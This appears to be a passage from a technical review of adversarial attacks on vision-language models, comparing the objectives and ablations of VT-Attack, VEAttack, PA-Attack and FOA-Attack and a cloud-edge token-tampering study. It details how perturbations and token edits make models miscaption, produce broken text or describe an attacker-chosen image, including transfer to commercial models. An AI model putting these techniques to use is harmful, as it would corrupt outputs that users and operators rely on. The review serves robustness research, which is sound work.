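An attack can move a whole cluster (translation), spread its tokens apart (dispersion), or move tokens from one cluster to another (reassignment). The centre loss mixes these three effects, so each needs its own measure.

The natural measure of translation is the shift of the mean, $\lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert$, relative to the cluster's spread before the attack. For dispersion, it is the ratio $S'/S$ of the scatter after the attack to the scatter before. In the four-token example, this ratio is 1 for the common shift, 9.7 for the outward move and 1.3 for the near-reflection.

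One weakness of the scatter ratio is that it can rise without the clusters becoming less distinct. If an attack doubles the length of every token in the image, each cluster's scatter increases fourfold, but so do the squared distances between clusters, so the grouping is as clear as before. The silhouette coefficient stays the same in this case, which makes it a useful second measure.

The other weakness is that a single stray token can dominate the scatter ratio. Suppose one token in a cluster of 30 moves a very long way and the other 29 stay where they were. About 29/30 of its squared displacement then counts as scatter and only 1/30 as movement of the mean, so the cluster seems to have broken up even though only one token moved. This matters in practice because *PA-Attack* (2026) reports that a plain attack on the vision encoder kept concentrating its changes on a few tokens. Such an attack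 is certainly not a uniform translation, but a large scatter ratio would not show that most of the object's tokens had moved apart. Listing each token's displacement, or at least the median, would show whether they had.

Reassignment is the easiest of the three to measure incorrectly. Clustering the attacked tokens afresh and comparing the new grouping with the original one, using the adjusted Rand index, is better than counting the tokens whose nearest clean centre has changed. The count can report reassignment even when the groups are intact. Suppose the example has a second cluster at (6,0), (8,0), (6,2) and (8,2), with its centre at (7,1), and only the first cluster moves by (3,0). Two of the first cluster's four tokens are now closer to (7,1) than to their old centre at (1,1), so the count gives a reassignment rate of one half for that cluster. But running k-means again on the eight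 attacked tokens with $k = 2$ recovers exactly the original two groups.

### Evidence from discrete tokenizers

Experiments on discrete image tokenizers, a related kind of encoder, show why the distinction matters. These tokenizers compute a vector for each token and replace it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The entries work like cluster centres, but all images share them, so they are not token clusters in the sense used here. The codebook still makes reassignment easy to count, because a token either keeps its entry or gets a new one.

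Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked TiTok, a tokenizer that encodes an image as 128 codes. They used the equivalent of the token loss, computed before the vectors are replaced by codes, and checked whether the attack fooled FuseLIP, a model that reads those codes. At a budget of 4/255, successful attacks changed about 127 of the 128 codes on average, and failed attacks changed about 125 or 126, so changing a token's code does not explain which attacks worked.

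They also compared the token loss with three variants. One measures the distance from the clean token's codebook entry, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a centre loss, but the paper's formulas and wording are inconsistent about which of two variants this is. If the formulas are right, the token loss was the stronger attack on FuseLIP, meaning it left accuracy lower, in five of six settings. If the wording is right, it was stronger in all six. In the small FuseLIP model at 4/255, accuracy fell to 37.8% with the token loss and to 39.7% or 50.5% with the codebook loss, depending on which variant that is. So the target that VT-Attack adds brought no advantage here. However, a codebook entry is not the mean of one image's tokens, and this result can only be suggestive about CLIP.

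In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) separated reassignment from displacement more directly. They attacked LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model for medical images, through its discrete tokenizer, MedITok. Both of their main attacks push each token towards the nearest boundary between codes, but one gets no further reward once the token has crossed, while the other keeps pushing. They then tested the model on 99 image-question pairs that it had answered correctly when the images were clean. The questions asked what kind of scan an image was or which part of the body it showed.

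| Attack | Budget | Codes changed | Displacement | Answers still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at the boundary | 2/255 | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| Keeps pushing | 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| Stops at the boundary | 8/255 | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
| Keeps pushing | 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, both attacks changed every code, but only one ruined the answers, for example by making the model mistake a chest X-ray for an image of the abdomen. The other attack barely changed the answers, and random noise of the same size did no harm either, although it changed 74.6% of the codes. Codes can change without harming the answers if neighbouring codes represent nearly the same content, because a token that only just crosses a boundary still carries roughly the right information.

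Loughzali and colleagues conclude that harm depends on how far tokens move, not on whether they are reassigned. The first claim is less secure than the second. In their classification tests at 2/255, the attack that keeps pushing moved the tokens of VQ-16, another tokenizer, about twice as far as the attack that stops (75.3 against 35.9). Yet a classifier using those tokens did only slightly worse. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, was 0.836 instead of 0.864. With MedITok, a similar doubling lowered the AUC from 0.868 to 0.239. Distance clearly doesn't explain all of the harm, and direction probably matters too. The samples are small, the results have no confidence intervals, and LLaVA-Med is the only vision-language model in the study.

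The experiment is mainly useful as a template for other tests, because it holds one kind of change fixed while varying another. A comparable test of VT-Attack would hold the token loss fixed and vary the scatter.

### Captions from eight models

Wang and colleagues ran each loss separately, but did not run such a test. They drew 1,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set, computed perturbations with a budget of 8/255, and prompted eight vision-language models for a one-sentence description. LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo use OpenAI's CLIP. BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use EVA CLIP, a different encoder trained in a similar way. mPLUG-Owl-2 has an encoder that its developers trained further, without a matching text encoder. Every model was set to output the most likely next word, to keep randomness out of the comparison.

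The table gives average CLIP scores, so a lower number means a more damaging attack.

| Model | Clean | Token loss | Centre loss | Caption loss | Token and centre | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 31.94 | 20.83 | 20.58 | 22.81 | 20.55 | 20.33 |
| Otter | 30.87 | 18.58 | 17.78 | 19.26 | 17.51 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 31.49 | 19.54 | 19.32 | 19.92 | 18.63 | 18.18 |
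| OpenFlamingo | 31.95 | 17.98 | 17.84 | 19.10 | 17.41 | 17.48 |
| BLIP-2 | 30.44 | 21.01 | 20.76 | 21.14 | 20.41 | 20.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.45 | 21.11 | 21.09 | 21.50 | 21.10 | 20.64 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.07 | 20.45 | 20.82 | 20.52 | 20.31 | 20.47 |
| mPLUG-Owl-2 | 32.61 | 17.30 | 17.58 | – | 17.11 | – |

Any of the three losses severely degrades the captions. For comparison, an earlier end-to-end (white-box) attack lowered LLaVA's score only to 24.87, and an earlier attack based on CLIP's match between image and text reached 23.24.

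The caption loss was the weakest of the three on six of the seven models where it could be used. This fits Mei and colleagues' argument that a perturbation aimed at the class token has less effect on the patch tokens, the ones the language model receives. The caption loss still improved the attack on five of the seven models when combined with the other two losses.

The attack also worked on two models that were new at the time. InternLM-XComposer2's score fell from 32.17 to 20.43 and Honeybee's from 32.57 to 19.94. Random noise was a weak defence. When Wang and colleagues added noise as large as the attack's perturbation budget to the attacked images, BLIP-2's score recovered only from 20.32 to 22.67.

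People then judged Otter's answers to 30 prompts, ten for each of three tasks. One of the "general questions" is whether the image contains a mobile phone, and the "detailed questions" ask for a full description. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end | 0.812 | 0.137 | 0.174 | 0.374 |
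| Caption loss | 0.860 | 0.315 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Token loss | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| Centre loss | 0.892 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| Token and centre | 0.898 | 0.723 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| All three | 0.914 | 0.715 | 0.828 | 0.816 |

The end-to-end attack spoiled most captions but hardly affected answers to general questions, where even random noise had a success rate of 11.4%. Attacks using losses on patch tokens damaged results on all three tasks. This is good evidence that an attacker can do broad harm through the patch tokens without knowing what the user will ask.

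### The margin between the token and centre losses

Comparing the token loss with the centre loss tests the effect of pushing tokens outward, since the two losses differ only in that push. The centre loss did more damage on six of the eight models. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time, and the eight models are not independent trials. They share three encoders, and models with the same encoder received the same attacked images. The centre loss did more damage on all four models with OpenAI's CLIP and two of the three with EVA CLIP, but less on mPLUG-Owl-2.

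The margins are also tiny. On LLaVA, the token loss lowered the score by 11.11 points and the centre loss by 11.36. Averaged over all eight models, the centre loss lowered the score by 0.13 points more than the token loss, but without Otter the difference is only 0.03 points.

The centre loss's advantage in success rate on Otter is only 0.003 (0.792 against 0.789). Neither the paper nor its supplement gives error bars. Even if each rate rested on 1,000 independent answers, its standard error would be about 0.013, roughly four times the advantage. Comparing results on the same images could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. The printed average for all three losses, 0.816, also differs by 0.003 from the average of the separate task rates, 0.819.

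The combined attack supports the same conclusion. It did more damage than either loss alone on seven of the eight models. If the losses were squared distances, adding them would only move the target to a point halfway between the token and its centre, so one might expect an effect between those of the two losses. Perhaps these were KL losses, for which this argument fails, or perhaps differences of a few tenths of a point depend on details of the optimization that have little to do with clusters.

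Clusters may still matter despite the small margin, because the attack may have hit its limits at a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues found that its effect on LLaVA grew with the budget up to 8/255 but not reliably beyond that, and that running more than 800 steps added little. If the token loss alone already scatters every cluster, the centre loss has no clusters left to disrupt. A comparison at 1/255 or 2/255 would be more informative, because the displacement would be closer to the clean spread and the effects of the two losses could differ more.

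### The missing cluster measurements

To show what the attack does to the clusters, which the results above don't measure, Wang and colleagues use t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In their plots, tokens attacked with the token loss or the centre loss lie well away from the clean tokens, while those attacked with the caption loss stay nearer. In a separate example, some tokens moved by the token loss remain near the original clusters, which they take as support for adding the centre loss.

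The plots don't support conclusions that strong, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not the distances between groups or the sizes of groups. Two sets of tokens can appear far apart in a plot because every token's nearest neighbours belong to its own set, even if the sets lie fairly close together in the original space. A reader also can't use the plots to compare a cluster's scatter before and after the attack. The two plots also conflict, since one suggests that the token loss moves tokens well away from where they started and the other that it may leave them nearby. Reporting the shift of the mean, the scatter ratio and a new k-means grouping would have settled the question, using data that the attack already computes.

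The paper and its supplement also omit the fixed range in which Wang and colleagues searched for the number of clusters, $k$, and the values they chose. This matters because $k$ determines what the centre loss does. With $k = 1$, the loss pushes every token away from the average of the whole image, regardless of objects. With as many clusters as tokens, each centre coincides with its token, so the centre loss becomes the token loss. The loss targets groups such as fur and ground only when $k$ is between these extremes.

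A simple control, which Wang and colleagues do not report, would show whether those groups matter. The attacker could assign the tokens to random groups of the same sizes as the k-means clusters and use the means of those random groups as centres. For large groups, these means lie near the average of all the tokens, so the loss would still push tokens outward, but not away from the centre of any particular object. If the random centres did as much damage as the real ones, the benefit of the centre loss would not come from token clusters.

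### Complex images and stock captions

They measured each photograph's complexity by counting the regions that SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, found in it. Against LLaVA, the success rates of the token loss and the centre loss fell as complexity rose, but the caption loss was not sensitive to it. Their explanation is that a complex photograph puts more intricate information into its tokens, whereas a short caption can summarize even a busy scene.

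The result doesn't support the idea that breaking up clusters is the main cause of failure, but it doesn't rule out much either. If that idea were right, one might expect busy photographs, with many small groups close together, to be easy to disrupt. But a budget large enough to move all the tokens of a plain scene in damaging directions may be too small for a scene with twenty objects. A generic wrong caption, such as one about people standing together, may also be accidentally right more often for a crowded photograph, though that should have protected against the caption loss too, and apparently it didn't.

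In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, models with the same encoder give unrelated captions for the same attacked image. The researchers infer that the image no longer has a strong meaning of its own. If the attack had moved the dog's tokens together into the region of cellphone tokens, the models should tend to agree on the cellphone.

LLaVA's answers look more like stock phrases than misperceptions. It described monkeys in a tree as "a person holding a cup", a boy beside a fire truck as a man with a red cell phone, and a dog on the grass as a person holding a piece of wood. Four of the ten extra LLaVA examples in the supplement are strings of "a", "the" and "question". These are selected cases, so the proportions mean little. Still, they are more consistent with tokens losing their usable content than with tokens taking on the content of some other object.

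The attacks also raised the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word. A model with no uncertainty would have a perplexity of 1. LLaVA's perplexity rose from 1.716 on clean images to 4.287 with the token loss and 4.580 with the centre loss. BLIP-2's rose from 2.443 to about 3.0 with either loss. But BLIP-2's highest value, 3.261, came from the caption loss, which appeared to move the patch tokens least, so uncertainty does not simply increase with the distance tokens move.

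Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA an attacked image and asked it questions unrelated to the image. Asked for the capital of France, it answered that a person was holding a red glass ball. Asked what artificial intelligence is, or how to bake a cake, it produced broken strings of small words. They suggest that LLaVA is especially sensitive because its projector is so simple. These failures are hard to explain by lost relations between neighbouring patches, since the questions can be answered without the picture. The attacked tokens seem to disturb the language model more generally, perhaps because they lie far from any tokens in its training data.

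## Later encoder attacks: VEAttack, PA-Attack and FOA-Attack

VEAttack turns patch tokens away from their directions in the clean image, and its objective has no cluster term. In most tests it does more damage than VT-Attack while using a tenth of the steps. PA-Attack and FOA-Attack use clusters as targets, pushing the tokens of the attacked image towards cluster averages taken from other images.

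### VEAttack's objective

Mei and colleagues designed VEAttack as an encoder-only attack that needs no caption and no text encoder. Let $t_i$ be a clean patch token, $t_i'$ the same token after the attack and $N$ the number of tokens. Written token by token, as in *PA-Attack*, the attack maximizes

$$L_{\cos} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \cos(t_i', t_i).$$

The loss is −1 on the clean image, 0 if every token is at right angles to its clean version, and 1 if every token points the opposite way.

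At that maximum, the clusters could still be fully intact. Replacing every token $t_i$ with $-t_i$ doesn't change the distances between tokens, so k-means would find the same groups as before. An attack with a small budget is unlikely to reach that maximum, but the objective doesn't require the clusters to break up. Mei and colleagues do not report whether the clusters break up.

### The change after the projector

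An encoder-only attack would fail if the projector filtered out the change it makes. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear projector with a positive smallest singular value can't do this. Let $\Delta$ hold the changes in the patch tokens, one per row, and let $W$ be the projector's matrix. Then

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_F.$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is the smallest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The paper reports 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with 7 billion weights. A change in the tokens with norm 10 would then change the language model's input by at least 5.97. The value can be above zero because the projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which is enough dimensions to preserve every direction.

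The proof doesn't cover the LLaVA models in their experiments, though. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector has a nonlinear function between its layers, and such a function can map different inputs to the same output. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns both −1 and −5 into 0. Mei and colleagues also don't specify which matrix the value 0.597 belongs to. Better evidence comes from their measurements, in which the change after the projector grew along with the change before it as they raised the budget.

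Even a large change in the language model's input doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The bound holds for every change of a given size, including harmless ones. One attack on LLaVA-Med's tokenizer moved every token to a new code but barely changed the answers.

### Attacking the class token

Mei and colleagues' second proposition concerns attacks on the class token, which LLaVA's language model doesn't receive. If such an attack moves the class token by a distance $D$, the patch tokens also move as a side effect, and the proposition gives an upper limit on how far.

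Take a single self-attention layer with $n$ patches and nearly equal attention weights. The class token draws only about $1/n$ of its average from each patch, so an attack that follows the gradient changes each patch's input by only about $D/n$. Each patch token then moves for three reasons: its own input has changed, it attends to the changed class token, and it attends to the other changed patches. Each effect contributes about $D/n$, so a patch token moves by at most about $3D/n$. Over all $n$ patches, the combined movement is at most

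$$\sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{3D}{n} = \frac{3D}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 256 patches, this is about $0.19D$, whereas an attack aimed at the patch tokens could move them by the full $D$.

The factor of 3 assumes that the value matrix barely stretches vectors. Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23 for the value matrix in the last layer, which raises the factor to about 4 and the result to $0.25D$. A bigger weakness is that CLIP's encoder has 24 layers, and its attention weights may be far from equal. The comparison also assumes the same $D$ for both attacks, although one pixel budget may move the class token and the patch tokens by very different amounts.

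Their experiments support the practical conclusion better than the proof does. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, the CIDEr score for captions of COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when they attacked only the class token. It fell to 22.0 when they attacked the class and patch tokens together, and to 10.8 when they attacked only the patch tokens. Including the class token weakened the attack, presumably because it used up part of the budget.

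The result may not hold for every model. VT-Attack's caption loss acts on the class token, and it improved the combined attack on five of seven models. On MiniGPT-4 at 8/255, an older attack on the class token alone left a CIDEr score of 5.4, while VEAttack left 10.0. (Those are the figures in the table of Mei and colleagues; their text gives 13.7 for VEAttack.)

### VEAttack against VT-Attack

Mei and colleagues compared the two attacks on OpenFlamingo and on the versions of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion weights. Flickr30k is another captioning dataset. VQAv2 contains questions about everyday photographs, TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are present. The scores are averages over the three models, and lower scores mean more damage.

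| Test | Clean | VT-Attack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 2/255 | VT-Attack, 4/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 32.3 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 49.1 | 39.5 | 26.5 | 36.3 |
| POPE (F1 score, %) | 78.1 | 64.4 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 |

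VEAttack did more damage than VT-Attack in nine of the ten comparisons, even though it ran for 100 steps and VT-Attack ran for 1,000. On the full COCO test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack took 8.5 hours and VT-Attack took 65.

The exception is VQAv2 at 4/255, where VT-Attack's advantage comes entirely from LLaVA. VT-Attack reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's accuracy to 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack, but it was the weaker attack on OpenFlamingo. One possible reason is that a model can guess the answers to many VQAv2 questions without the picture, so it will often be right after losing the image if it still answers sensibly. Broken strings of words will nearly always be wrong, and LLaVA produced such strings in some of the published examples of VT-Attack.

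Access to the language model still helps an attacker, especially on question answering. The strongest white-box attack in the comparison reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B to a CIDEr score of 3.1 on COCO and 0.0% accuracy on TextVQA. VEAttack reduced it to a CIDEr score of 7.1 and 10.1% accuracy, in about a fifth of the time.

### The choice of distance

These scores alone don't show that a cluster term is useless or harmful, because the attacks also differ in how they measure distance. VT-Attack uses mean squared error or KL divergence, and VEAttack uses the cosine. Mei and colleagues tried all three distances in VEAttack, without a cluster term. The table gives their results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with a shorter run of VT-Attack from *PA-Attack*.

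| Attack | Steps | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| VEAttack, cosine | 100 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| VEAttack, Euclidean | 100 | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| VEAttack, KL | 100 | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 |
| VT-Attack | 1,000 | 50.8 | 12.2 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| VT-Attack | 150 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 60.1 | 28.3 |

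At 2/255, changing only the distance measure raises VEAttack's COCO score from 10.8 to 46.9 or 70.0. VT-Attack's score of 50.8 lies between those two higher scores, so the choice of distance measure could explain VEAttack's whole lead in that test.

At 4/255, VT-Attack with 150 steps lowered the COCO score to 29.5, compared with 39.6 for the Euclidean version and 34.3 for the KL version. The centre loss may have contributed to this, but so may the caption loss or the 50 extra steps. At 2/255, the same 150-step run was much weaker than the Euclidean version and only slightly stronger than the KL version. These comparisons don't show whether the cluster term helps.

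Mei and colleagues describe the cosine as the best choice in every test, but in their table KL did more damage on VQAv2 at 4/255 (33.2% against 38.4%). If VT-Attack used KL in this comparison, that could explain part of its success on VQAv2.

They suggest that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few entries of the token vectors, where the projector may be less sensitive. A Euclidean loss can also concentrate the change in a few tokens, because moving one token by 16 units adds as much to the squared distance as moving 256 tokens by one unit each. With a cosine loss, one token out of 256 can supply at most 1/256 of the maximum increase, so a strong attack has to change the direction of many tokens. Making a token longer without changing its direction does not increase the cosine loss.

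A fair test of the cluster term would add it to VEAttack in cosine form, with the same steps and budget. The term would probably make little difference because, as with squared distance, adding the centre only moves the attack's reference point halfway from the clean token to its centre. If the token and centre are 40 degrees apart, the ideal direction turns by only 20 degrees.

### PA-Attack: steering towards a prototype

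VEAttack's loss pushes tokens away from their clean values, but not in any particular direction. *PA-Attack* adds a destination, built from 3,000 COCO photographs outside the test set. The encoder turns each photograph into a grid of 256 tokens, or 262,144 numbers. Principal component analysis compresses each grid to 1,024 numbers, and k-means sorts the compressed grids into 20 groups. Each group's prototype is the average of its original grids, with one vector for each patch position.

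These groups contain whole images, so they are not token clusters. A prototype might average 150 photographs with similar layouts, but it doesn't represent the fur or the ground in any one of them.

For each new photograph, the attack picks the prototype least similar to the clean tokens. With $p_i$ for the prototype's vector at position $i$, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i w_i \left[\cos(t_i', p_i) - \cos(t_i', t_i)\right].$$

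The weight $w_i$ depends on how strongly the class token attends to patch $i$ in a middle layer. The reasoning is that many tokens are redundant, since LLaVA keeps much of its performance when half of them are masked. After 50 steps, the attack recomputes the weights from the partly attacked image and runs 100 more.

Maximizing the bracket in the formula does not necessarily move the attacked token closer to the prototype. If a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1, the bracket equals $\hat t_i' \cdot (\hat p_i - \hat t_i)$, so it is largest when the attacked token points along $\hat p_i - \hat t_i$. If the clean token and the prototype are 60 degrees apart, this direction is 120 degrees from the clean token and 60 degrees from the prototype, so the token ends up no closer to the prototype than it started. The prototype serves to select one of the many directions that lead away from the clean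 token.

At 4/255, PA-Attack reduced scores by an average of 75.1% over the five datasets and three models of the VEAttack comparison, while VEAttack reduced them by 68.4%. The gap was wider at 2/255, with reductions of 72.6% and 61.5%. PA-Attack used 50 more steps than VEAttack, and its ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much the extra steps contributed. The figures below are average score reductions over COCO, Flickr30k, TextVQA and VQAv2 at 4/255.

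| Version | Steps | Score reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine loss only | 100 | 76.7% |
| With attention weights | 100 | 77.4% |
| With prototype | 100 | 79.7% |
| With both | 100 | 80.2% |
| Cosine loss only | 150 | 78.8% |
| With both | 150 | 81.8% |
| With both, weights recomputed | 150 | 83.7% |

The prototype adds 3.0 points at 100 steps, while 50 extra steps alone add 2.1. Attention weights add less than one point on their own, but recomputing them partway adds 1.9.

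Another ablation compares destinations on COCO, Flickr30k and VQAv2. The most dissimilar prototype gave an average reduction of 82.9%, and the most similar prototype 81.6%. A "mean sample", apparently the plain average of the guidance photographs, gave 81.8% without any clustering. The most dissimilar single photograph gave 80.6%, but the most similar gave only 61.4%, presumably because moving towards it conflicts with moving away from the clean image.

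Clustering therefore adds 1.1 points over a plain average. That margin is too small to rely on, because the tests used 500 images per dataset and the paper gives no error bars. The number of prototypes also made little difference in a separate test of the prototype loss, where 10 prototypes gave 74.3%, 20 gave 74.4% and 30 gave 73.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a stable, averaged target.

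Moving tokens towards this average might even pull their clusters together. Averaging many photographs removes much of what distinguishes one patch position from another, so the tokens could become more alike. The attack would then ruin the caption by merging the fur and ground tokens rather than scattering them. *PA-Attack* does not measure whether this happens.

### FOA-Attack: matching cluster centres

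FOA-Attack has the more ambitious goal of making a model describe a chosen target image. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) aimed it at commercial models whose weights are secret. They computed each perturbation on three CLIP encoders, with a large budget of 16/255, and relied on it to transfer to the commercial models.

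One part of the loss pulls the class token of the attacked image towards that of the target image. The other part uses true token clusters. At every step, the attack runs k-means separately on the patch tokens of the attacked image and the target image. It keeps only the cluster centres, then determines which of the attacked image's centres should move towards which of the target's.

FOA-Attack matches cluster centres in the attacked image to those in the target image using optimal transport, a method for moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost. Each centre in the attacked image supplies an equal share of the goods, and each centre in the target image receives an equal share. The cost of moving one unit between two centres is one minus their cosine similarity.

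Suppose the attacked photograph has a fur cluster and a ground cluster, and the target photograph shows a cup on a table. Partway through the attack, the costs might be as follows.

| | Table | Cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fur | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both clusters in the dog photograph, ground and fur, are closest to the table. If each moved to its nearest counterpart, neither would move towards the cup. Optimal transport requires the cup to receive half of the total weight. Matching ground to table and fur to cup gives an average distance of (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30, while the reverse gives (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.50. Optimal transport uses the matching with the smaller average, so the fur moves towards the cup even though the table is closer.

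Jia and colleagues use a smoothed version that is faster to compute and allows some mixing of the two plans. With their smoothing setting of 0.1, 88% of the goods follow the cheaper plan and 12% follow the other, for a loss of about 0.32. The attack then changes the pixels to lower this loss.

FOA-Attack uses clusters in almost the opposite way from VT-Attack. Each cluster centre is the mean of its tokens, so as long as cluster memberships stay the same, the loss pulls every token in a cluster in the same direction by the same amount. The loss rewards moving the fur cluster as a block and has no term for spreading it out.

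### The evidence for clustering in FOA-Attack

Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the captions of the attacked image and the target image to be similar enough. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FOA-Attack succeeded on 79.6% of images, and the best earlier method, M-Attack, on 68.3%. On the commercial models of the time, FOA-Attack's success rate ranged from roughly one image in eight to three in four, but was higher than M-Attack's on every model.

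How much the clusters contribute is much less certain. In an ablation on 100 images and two commercial models, removing the patch-level loss lowered the success rate from 81% to 76% on one model and from 16% to 12% on the other. With so few images, differences of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

The full attack started with three centres per image and tried again with five if the first attempt failed. When Jia and colleagues allowed only the attempt with three centres, success was 76% and 12%, the same as without any patch-level loss. Allowing further attempts with eight and ten centres raised success to 84% and 18%, while the running time rose from 113 to 410 minutes. A second attempt can sometimes succeed whatever the number of centres, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more clusters from the benefit of more attempts. Repeating the attack with three centres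 each time would have been a simple control.

### The 2026 successor

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduced the successor, IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It avoids retries by using ten clusters throughout, and it relaxes the rule that every cluster must have a match. A patch of sky in the dog photograph may have no sensible counterpart in a picture of a cup, and forcing a match could push its tokens in a useless direction.

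The method rates each cluster in the attacked image by its highest cosine similarity with any target cluster. Suppose the ratings are 0.8 for the ground, 0.7 for the fur and 0.1 for the sky. The sky's rating is about a fifth of the mean, which is 0.53. This reduces the penalty for leaving some of the sky's share unmatched to about a fifth of its normal size, so the plan can leave most of that share unmatched.

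In tests on 100 image pairs and six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. The success rate was 81.2% with the older rule that every cluster must match, and 69.2% without any patch-level loss. The 16-point drop from removing the patch-level loss is much better evidence for patch-level matching than the 2025 ablation. The new attack also gives this loss ten times its earlier weight, which may be one reason removing it now matters more.

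But the ablation removes the patch tokens from the loss altogether, so it doesn't show that they need to be clustered first. Jia and colleagues argue that matching individual tokens would add redundant and noisy pairs, but their main ablations don't test this. Success also shows no clear pattern as the number of clusters changes. It averaged 82.2% with six clusters, 79.3% with eight, 85.5% with ten and between 82.8% and 83.8% with twelve to sixteen.

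They also prove that optimal transport can beat a plan that matches every cluster equally with every other. The proof assumes that each cluster has one true counterpart and that every other match costs more by at least $\Delta$. With $K$ clusters and a smoothing setting of $\varepsilon$, the share of goods sent to wrong counterparts is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon \log K}{\Delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $K = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, this is 0.46, compared with 0.9 for equal matching. Concluding that the attack transfers better also requires assuming that moving towards true counterparts helps on the unseen model more than moving towards wrong ones. This assumption matters most to an attacker, and only experiments can establish it. In August 2026, the attack succeeded on about two thirds of image pairs across five recent commercial models, so something in the combined method transfers.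 Training the perturbation under varied brightness and colour may explain much of this success, since removing that step lowered success in the ablation to 67.5%.

### Clusters as targets and as destinations

VEAttack ruins captions with a cosine loss on individual tokens, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a cluster term. The choice of distance measure has a far larger measured effect than any cluster term. VEAttack may still break up the clusters, because tokens that turn in different directions will scatter whether or not the loss rewards it.

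When an attack moves an image's features towards clusters, the clusters mainly serve as averages. PA-Attack gets nearly the same benefit from one average over all its photographs, so sorting them into groups adds little. In FOA-Attack and its successor, cluster centres summarise what the target image contains, and optimal transport keeps the attack from matching only some of that content, such as a table but not the cup on it. This could plausibly work better than a single average, but nobody has yet separated its benefit from that of using patch tokens at all.

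FOA-Attack's successes suggest that a caption can be wrong even when the clusters aren't scattered. When this targeted attack succeeds, the model describes the subject of the target image, so its visual tokens must carry usable information about that subject. Losing the relations between tokens would not by itself make a model name a cup that isn't there, but new content in the tokens would, and an attack could add it while leaving the clusters largely intact. However, FOA-Attack's papers don't report cluster measurements on the models it fools, and its perturbation budget is two to eight times larger than those in the encoder-only comparisons.

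## How language models respond to damaged visual tokens

An attack on an image's pixels changes the tokens' content, the distances between them and their clusters at once. Editing the tokens after the encoder runs gives more control. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* to study a security problem in cloud-edge inference, where a small device runs the vision encoder and projector, then sends the projected tokens to a server that runs the language model. An attacker on the connection could alter the tokens without changing the image.

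### Four ways to edit a token

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from two openly released families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. They picked a random 10% of each image's tokens and edited them in one of four ways. Permutation shuffles the chosen tokens among their positions. Masking replaces each one with zeros, and Gaussian noise adds a random vector to it. A sign flip turns a token $v$ into $-v$, which has the same length but points the opposite way. They also tried larger shares, up to every token in the image.

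The table gives accuracy on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, for one model with 7 or 8 billion weights from each family.

| Edit | Qwen, 10% of tokens | Qwen, all tokens | InternVL, 10% of tokens | InternVL, all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Permutation | 83.1% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 22.4% |
| Masking | 75.0% | 0.2% | 81.7% | 1.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.5% | 0.1% | 79.3% | 0.8% |
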